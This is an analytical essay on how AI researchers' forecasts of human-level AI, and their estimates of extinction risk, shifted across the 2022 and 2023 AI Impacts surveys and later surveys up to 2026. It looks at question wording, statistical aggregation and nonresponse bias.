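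| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who named years | 29 | 17 | 12 fewer |
| Respondents who named probabilities | 46 | 34 | 12 fewer |

The estimated wait fell by 12 years in both question formats, or by about 11 after subtracting the time between the surveys. People gave later dates when they had to name probabilities, and the gap between the formats was 17 years in both 2022 and 2023. Because the gap stayed the same, whatever causes it can't have produced the change between the surveys.

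There is a little evidence from outside AI on which format is more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches in an experiment and found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values and asking for probabilities. People gave more accurate and more coherent answers that way, and most preferred it. The equivalent here is fixing the years, which would favour the longer estimate of 34 years. This is weak evidence, though, because the advantage was slight, it comes from one experiment, and the AI surveys asked about machines that don't exist yet.

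The choice of milestone matters even more, since the 50% date for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI. In the fixed-years format, Adamczewski reports a median 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years and a median 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible reasons to those in the first section, both from testing the questions on people. Some respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may answer as if full automation meant that employers had actually replaced everyone, even though the instructions are to think about feasibility. If either suggestion is right, the two questions measure somewhat different things and both answers could be sensible. If neither is right, the same researchers hold two views of the future that are most of a lifetime apart, and which one they give depends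 on the wording.

The survey also estimated the date indirectly by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended each person's answer in a straight line, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The team calls this a rough check. Most respondents thought progress was speeding up, which would make a straight line too slow, but human-level performance in most areas of AI would still leave many tasks that no area covers.

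Each version of the question drew earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, so the evidence that opinion changed is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date. We can be fairly confident that researchers' forecasts moved earlier after ChatGPT, by about a decade on the HLMI question. But the date by which they expect human-level AI is 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on which group of respondents is asked.

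### Other curves and other averages

The dates could still depend on the statistical choices used to calculate them. Adamczewski tested the main choices on the 2023 data in a report that AI Impacts published on its site.

The gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, and it often changes one of the respondent's answers. The error is small in most cases, but it is severe in roughly the worst 15%, because the fitting method tends to match two points closely and ignore the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

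Adamczewski tried a scoring rule that penalizes such errors heavily, then other standard families of curves, and finally flexible curves that pass through all three points. Individual fits improved a great deal, but the aggregate forecast hardly changed, and he rates the effect of the choice of curve as minimal. He says he doesn't fully understand why the errors cancel out so thoroughly.

The choice of how to combine the curves matters more. He took the median probability for each year, the one given by the middle respondent, instead of the mean. The median curve starts below the mean curve because most respondents give HLMI a very small chance in the early years, while a hopeful minority pulls the mean up. It later rises above the mean curve, once most respondents think HLMI is nearly certain and a doubtful minority holds the mean down. The median is less sensitive to these minorities, so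 it produces a steeper and more confident forecast. The two curves are close together around the 50% point, so the choice has little effect on the 2047 date, but it has more effect on the survey's 10% and 90% dates.

The literature on combining forecasts does not settle which method is best. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares averaging the probabilities for each year with averaging the years for each probability. Both methods give forecasts with the same mean, but averaging the years always gives a narrower forecast. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) illustrates the difference with two bell curves whose centres are far apart. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast with two humps, while averaging their values gives a single bell in between. Adamczewski found a similar split in the FAOL forecasts. When he plotted respondents'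 chances of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, one cluster was near zero and another near certainty, so a single curve centred between them would describe a view that few researchers hold.

Some forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which is more sensitive to very small and very large probabilities than the ordinary average. For answers of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the 1% drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average is still about 5%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric result 0%, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could only use the method after capping the extreme answers. He found that it matched the published curves when he treated every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. In effect, differences among the most confident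 answers have little influence on the standard method's results.

His largest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, with equal weight for each:

| 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

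Adamczewski's code puts the FAOL date at 2110, whereas Grace and colleagues put it at 2116. His pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date, and nearly all of that difference comes from including FAOL. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is. He did not reanalyze the 2022 survey in the same way, so anyone who compares 2073 with the older 2060 date will wrongly conclude that researchers' timelines grew longer after ChatGPT. The dates for both questions behind the pooled figure moved earlier.

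He is more confident that the charts should show how much researchers disagree. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how widely opinions varied. When he plotted the range that covers 95% of individual forecasts, it filled almost the entire chart. Even the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048.

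Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

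## Risk estimates and concern between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but no average risk estimate rose by more than half a percentage point, and one fell by five points. The evidence for the common claim that AI researchers became more worried after ChatGPT comes from open letters and a few well-known researchers who changed their minds, rather than from survey averages.

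### The answers in both years

Grace and colleagues give these results for the five-outcome question (the first row) and the direct extinction questions:

| Question | Answers, 2022 and 2023 | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 559; 2,704 | 5%; 5% | 14%; 9% |
| Extinction-level outcome from future AI advances | 149; 1,321 | 5%; 5% | 15.7%; 16.2% |
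| Extinction-level outcome from human inability to control advanced AI | 162; 661 | 10%; 10% | 20.5%; 19.4% |
| Extinction-level outcome from future AI advances within 100 years | not asked; 655 | not asked; 5% | not asked; 14.4% |

On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. The median could stay the same despite this drop because many respondents gave answers close to it. In 2023, 58% gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%.

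The fall doesn't necessarily mean that researchers felt reassured. The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so some of the probability moved to less extreme outcomes. Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

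Answers to the direct questions hardly changed, and their spread stayed the same. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years on the general question and 29 points in both years on the question about losing control.

Attitudes to safety research were nearly as steady. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize it more went from 68% to 70%, after a much larger rise between 2016 and 2022. With 263 answers in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of safety research, on detecting and reducing bias in AI models, but this made no detectable difference to their answers. The share who said that people's concerns about AI come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research fell from 59% in 2022 to 55%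 in 2023.

Concern about harms short of extinction may have risen, but there is no earlier figure for comparison because the survey question about them was new in 2023. It covered eleven scenarios over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86% thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about false information such as deepfakes, 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

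### Why an earlier date need not raise the estimate

Shorter timelines are compatible with flat risk estimates. Respondents answer the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so expecting it earlier is not by itself a reason to change their answers.

Suppose a researcher gave HLMI a 60% chance of arriving this century in 2022 and a 90% chance in 2023, and both times thought it had a 10% chance of going extremely badly if it arrived. Multiplying the two chances, her overall estimate for the century rises from 6% to 9%, but her answer to the survey question stays at 10%.

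The direct question with a 100-year limit is the one whose answers should change when respondents expect HLMI sooner, but AI Impacts didn't ask it in 2022. The answers might not have changed much anyway. In 2023, the mean was 14.4% with the time limit and 16.2% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Respondents either already placed most of the danger within the next century or paid little attention to the limit. In both cases, bringing HLMI forward from 2060 to 2047 would have changed their answers little.

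As a group, the respondents don't seem to have thought that faster AI progress means more danger. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose a faster one. There is a reasonable argument that the date should matter more to estimates of risk, because if HLMI comes thirteen years sooner, there are thirteen fewer years in which to learn how to make it safe.

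Respondents changed their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, but their expectations about what would follow it also stayed the same. Several questions concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and so speeds up its own improvement. In both years, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at every profession. The medians for thirty years after HLMI did not change either.

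This makes some sense, because arguments that AI could cause human extinction usually depend on more than skill with language, such as machines that try to gain power. The 2023 survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent rated below an even chance. Seeing a chatbot write good essays gives researchers little reason to change that estimate.

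### Whether the fall is real

Some people have claimed the opposite, that researchers became less worried, because the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the share giving at least 10% dropped by ten percentage points, more than four times the typical random error for samples of this size. But it could have happened without any researcher changing their mind.

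One difference between the surveys is that only 73% of participants finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. On the five-outcome question, 179 of the 738 people who started the 2022 survey gave no answer, compared with 74 of 2,778 in 2023. If those who left in 2022 were mainly people who found talk of extinction silly, the 2022 figures were too high.

About 268 of the 559 people who answered in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance. Missing answers could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 12 of the 179 people who did not answer shared that view, which is hard to believe. A smaller effect is quite possible. If those 179 people held the view half as often as those who answered, the 2022 share would have been 42%, and the fall would have been four points instead of ten.

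AI Impacts' defence against the charge that drop-out inflates its risk figures works much better for 2023 than for 2022. In the FAQ, Grace supposes that the 5% who left early were the least concerned people, and that another 5%, also among the least concerned, skipped the extinction question. The 2023 median would still be 5%. The same worst case in 2022 would put the true median at about the 34th percentile of the recorded answers, which is somewhere between 0% and 5%.

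However, if drop-out had inflated the 2022 answers, it should have inflated the answers to the direct extinction questions too, since people who quit the survey early answered neither kind. Those answers didn't fall. The samples were small, about 150 people for each version in 2022, so a change of several points could go undetected in either question alone. Combining the two questions, based on their sample sizes and spreads, gives an average change of about −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +2.7. This is consistent with a modest change in either direction, but hardly with a fall of five points.

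Whatever lowered the answers to the five-outcome question seems not to have affected the answers to the direct questions. The order of the survey may be responsible. In 2023, half of the respondents rated the eleven scenarios before they reached the five outcomes. Thinking about deepfakes and surveillance first may have led them to put more probability on an "on balance bad" future, which would leave less for the other four outcomes because the answers must add up to 100%. AI Impacts could test this by comparing the two halves of the sample.

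The four added venues are another possible explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the old and new venues in detail only on forecast dates, so they could have missed a difference in risk estimates.

There is good evidence that researchers' risk estimates did not rise much between the two surveys. The two medians and two means from the direct questions barely changed, and answers to the five-outcome question suggested a fall. The evidence for a fall is weaker, because it comes only from the five-outcome question, and the survey around that question had changed.

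### The public alarm of 2023

This result was surprising given the news that spring. Eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. The risks it raised ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and its references include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Anyone could sign the letter, and the institute counts 31,810 signatures.

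On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a shorter, one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included many leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

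Two of the academics were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He now thought it was very close, and asked, "How do we survive that?"

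Geoffrey Hinton's earlier view was close to the typical survey respondent's. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, his new estimate, which he called tentative, was 5 to 20 years.

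Bengio gives a fuller account of his own change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI and followed its reasoning, but he still believed that AI research was on a good path, "somehow looking the other way" from the risk. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

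When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. Then GPT-4 showed progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had argued in his papers would need ingredients that existing models lacked. As far as he could tell, the developers had mostly added computing power and data. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

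Bengio's worry grew more slowly, over the winter and spring. He signed the pause letter, started reading more about AI safety, and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He also worried about misuse, because someone could cheaply turn a harmless system into a malicious one. He describes the change as painful because it meant asking whether his life's work had been a mistake.

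Both men describe becoming more afraid once they expected advanced AI sooner, a link that seems to be missing from the survey answers. But neither gives a probability of extinction before and after, so their accounts don't show how either man's answer to the survey question would have changed. Bengio, for example, might have put the chance of disaster at 5% all along and only later started treating it as his own problem.

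### What signatures can show

In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction from AI. After that, the claim that nobody who really understood AI took extinction seriously was plainly false.

Open letters can't show how common the view was, because they record who signed but not who read them and disagreed. The pause letter has more names than the roughly 21,800 authors AI Impacts found at its six venues for 2022, but most of its signatories may never have published a paper on AI. A missing signature is also hard to interpret, since Hinton had not signed the pause letter but soon became the technology's best-known critic.

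It is also unclear how likely the signatories thought extinction was. A researcher could sincerely sign the one-sentence statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The pause letter calls for a policy, so some people worried about extinction will have refused to sign because they thought a pause was unworkable, while others will have signed because they were worried about jobs or propaganda. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) warns that the institute's answers may not match the signatories' views.

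A letter can gather thousands of signatures without anyone having become more worried. In summer 2022, 48% of respondents already gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If they were typical of the roughly 8,500 authors on that year's list, about 4,000 published researchers held this view months before ChatGPT. Most of them had never had anything to sign. According to the introduction to the extinction statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make that easier. Much of what changed in 2023 was probably what researchers would say in public, although the surveys didn't ask about that.

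A few prominent researchers changing their minds would also have little effect on the mean of a large sample. Grace and colleagues thank Bengio by name among the respondents in their preprint. Even if he had gone from being certain that HLMI would be safe to being certain that it would be disastrous, the 2023 mean would have risen by less than 0.04 percentage points.

### Dietterich's objection to the questions

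Some researchers think the survey answers are not worth much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main complaint was that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, and would prefer research that properly assesses each risk and benefit.

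Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of other concerns. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that governments already guess about a technology's future harms and benefits when they decide whether to rush or regulate it. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be deciding.

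Dietterich is right that the five-outcome answers are conditional on HLMI, and a report that leaves out the condition misstates them. But the condition can't explain the high numbers. The general extinction question doesn't mention HLMI, and its mean in 2023 was 16.2%, compared with 9% for the question that assumes HLMI.

His doubt about careful analysis has better support. Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet in both years, the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but as a group they rated the narrower risk as more likely. Spelling out how a disaster might happen probably makes it easier to imagine.

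Showing people examples of other risks can change their estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after they saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that the surveyed researchers meant anything so small. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see why they would write 5. That is a fair response to the worry about rounding, but it doesn't show that people who write 5% would keep that estimate after considering the odds of rare events.

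These objections matter less for the change between 2022 and 2023. The direct questions had the same wording in both years, so any bias from the wording would have affected both sets of answers. The finding that the estimates stayed about the same is therefore much more reliable than the estimates themselves.

### Who took part

Dietterich's refusal also points to possible nonresponse bias. If people who dislike the survey's outlook decline more often than people who share it, the results will overstate concern even if the questions are good. About 85% of those invited in 2023 did not reply, so this bias could be large.

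Grace first replies that the invitation was vague, so it gave people little to object to. Only about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its worries about AI, and response rates were much the same. She also points to the 5% median among people who had thought little about AI's social impacts, which can't be due to the most committed respondents.

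Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. A few wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, is among the named respondents. But when AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, two of the twelve who answered mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From this tiny poll, she guesses that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely.

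If 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions and would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the median for everyone invited would fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers to the five-outcome question, which is still 5%. The median would be lower only if opinion kept away many more people than that, or if those who were too busy to reply were less worried than those who replied.

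Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such a survey will favour junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. But seniority doesn't seem to make much difference to the risk estimates. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The group that differed most was people with at least twenty years in their field, at 48%.

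Other imbalances have the opposite effect. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. A representative sample might therefore have been slightly more worried. None of these comparisons can detect whether, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who replied held different views from those who didn't. Grace accepts that the team could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently.

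Nonresponse bias could have hidden a real rise in concern only if it had also changed between the two surveys. Worried researchers would have to have been less willing to answer in October 2023 than in summer 2022, or unworried ones more willing. A year of headlines about extinction might have prompted sceptics to respond, but the headlines gave worried researchers at least as good a reason to reply, and overall response rates were similar.

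## Researchers' views from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again, which could show whether forecasts kept changing after 2023, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for surveys more recent than the 2023 one. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon, and the AI Impacts methods FAQ also describes them as "coming soon".

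Another survey round, a year after the last, could have shown whether the thirteen-year shift to earlier dates was a one-off reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 or the start of a trend. Without it, the only comparable dates for HLMI are 2061, 2060 and 2047. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers since then, but they asked different questions or different people, so their results can't extend this series. Those results are better evidence of what researchers worry about and whether individuals have changed their minds.

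### What worried researchers in summer 2024

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London (UCL). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv since January 2020. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 of those responses, or about 4% of the number invited. (The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started.)

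This group is broader than the conference authors AI Impacts surveys. It includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for self-selection, as the team acknowledges. AI Impacts had a 15% response rate in 2023, helped by a payment of $50 per respondent.

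Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The result that attracted the most attention came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

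This 3% and the 5% median chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 AI Impacts survey can both be true, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. If a thousand researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of ending in human extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake videos, and all worried more about the videos, their median probability of extinction would be 5%, but none of them would name it as their main worry.

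The real respondents in 2023 held views fairly close to this. Over half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is harder to reconcile with UCL's result. You might expect someone who really believes there is a one-in-ten chance of human extinction to name it as their main worry. This may be partly because the AI Impacts question is conditional on HLMI and has no date, whereas a question about what "worries you" probably makes people think of things that are already happening. Another possibility is that many people who write 10% aren't firmly committed to the number and don't reason from it, as Dietterich suspected. The UCL data give his suspicion some support, but they aren't enough to separate the two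 explanations.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although the AI Impacts definition of an extinction-level outcome includes permanent disempowerment. Combined, the three would total 8.4%, or less if some answers fell under more than one, and would rank fourth on the list. But merging other neighbouring categories would raise their totals too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the categories are drawn, most researchers worried mainly about what people do with AI.

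Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so these answers do not show when respondents expected it. Few respondents named existential risk or alignment as their worry, though those who thought AGI inevitable did so more often (5%) than those who did not (1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the general AI Impacts approach of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The objection has some force, since a median of 5% conceals answers from 0% to far above 10%. But if researchers are instead asked an open question about one worry, someone who names deepfakes might think extinction impossible, or might think it fairly likely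 but be more bothered by deepfakes.

Other surveys in this period found the same mixture of hope and concern. A 2025 survey by Bao and colleagues, as described by O'Donovan and colleagues, sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive. The 1,013 AI experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center report were more optimistic about AI than the American public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

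MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries which AI risks are most urgent. Despite the more alarming headline, the study is not evidence that opinion had become more pessimistic since the UCL survey, because people who are asked to rank risks will naturally talk about risks.

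### The 2050 forecast

None of these surveys asked for a date. The best recent source for dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people in each round. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. They forecast alongside superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and a sample of the general public.

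In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. It also asked in which year this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% and gave a slightly earlier year, 2047.

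The 2050 date is conditional, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of about 40% by that year. An overall chance of 50% needs a conditional chance of 62.5%, which falls halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points, or somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from two questions don't multiply exactly.)

Set beside the 2047 from the AI Impacts survey of 2023, either date could pass for a retreat. A newspaper could write that experts had pushed human-level AI back by three years, or by ten. Neither headline would be right, because almost everything about the two forecasts differs:

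| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Authors at six AI venues | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists |
| Which work | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| How good | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
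| How cheap | Cheaper than human workers | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| What must happen | It becomes feasible | It is on sale, and most panellists agree it is AGI |
| Assumption | Science continues undisrupted | It happens before 2100 |
| 50% year | 2047 | 2050 |

Some of these differences should make LEAP's date earlier and others later. Leaving out physical work removes a large obstacle, since robots may well lag behind software. Allowing AI to cost five times as much as a person removes another. But the system must be commercially available, and a majority of a mixed panel must agree that it qualifies, which could take years after a laboratory first builds it. A footnote to the institute's article raises the standard further, to top human performance. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

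The two surveys also sampled different people. Economists on the panel were not eligible for the AI Impacts survey, and even a panel of only machine learning researchers would have been a different sample. The 2023 date shifted between 2040 and 2057 depending only on whether respondents named years or probabilities, so wording alone can produce a difference much larger than the three-year gap between the two surveys' estimates.

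LEAP cannot show a reversal in views on the AGI date because it has no earlier answers to the same question from the same people. Its panel did answer a question about AI's impact twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The AI Impacts series has no comparable panel evidence.

The question uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which grades technologies by their effect on society, roughly as the Richter scale grades earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

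Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most participants (74%) ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

So the average rose, though individual estimates moved a good deal in both directions. Experts' views of the most likely outcome shifted more visibly. Among those who answered twice, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% nine months later. By then, experts as a whole gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040.

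Forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 give some indirect evidence about timelines, because a person who comes to expect powerful AI sooner should also expect more of its effects by a fixed date. On this evidence, the panel's forecasts were still shifting towards earlier or larger effects in 2026, but much more gradually than researchers' forecasts had shifted between 2022 and 2023.

LEAP also offers some evidence on why risk estimates stayed flat in 2023 while the forecast dates moved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity about five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. If progress is rapid, they attribute roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves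 less time for policy and society to adapt.

The fivefold difference shows a link between speed and danger that seemed to be missing from the 2023 answers. Describing two scenarios side by side may prompt people to think about that link. The rapid scenario also involves much more capable AI, so part of the difference may come from the AI's capabilities rather than how soon they arrive.

### Laboratories and universities

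Averaging AI researchers' views may hide a split between those who build the most advanced models and those who don't. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion.

Seven of the 25 worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four more had worked at one before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

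The 25 interviewees are not a cross-section of the field. The team invited 182 researchers, whom it found by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", going through related conference workshops, asking for recommendations, and using contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety. All the interviewees therefore had at least some interest in the subject, so it is not very informative that 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the differences between them are more interesting.

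Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could have the rare ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

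The two groups also differed in how comfortably they could talk about AI that improves itself. Everyone at the leading companies described regular internal discussions of it, and some said their leaders encouraged these. A PhD student said that academics who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where failing to criticise looks like not knowing enough.

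Field's later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), reports three explanations that interviewees gave for the split. People who believe in the technology are more likely to leave academia for a company. Once there, they repeatedly see internal models beat expectations. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they have investors to impress. The first two are the selection and information explanations again, applied here to a gap among researchers. The third is about incentives, and if it is right, some of the apparent difference in belief is a difference in what people say.

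The finding is best read as a well-described hypothesis, since twenty-five conversations are too few to weigh these explanations against each other. There is also some doubt about the analysis, because one person developed the themes alone and the team used an AI model, Claude, to sort participants into the categories behind its charts.

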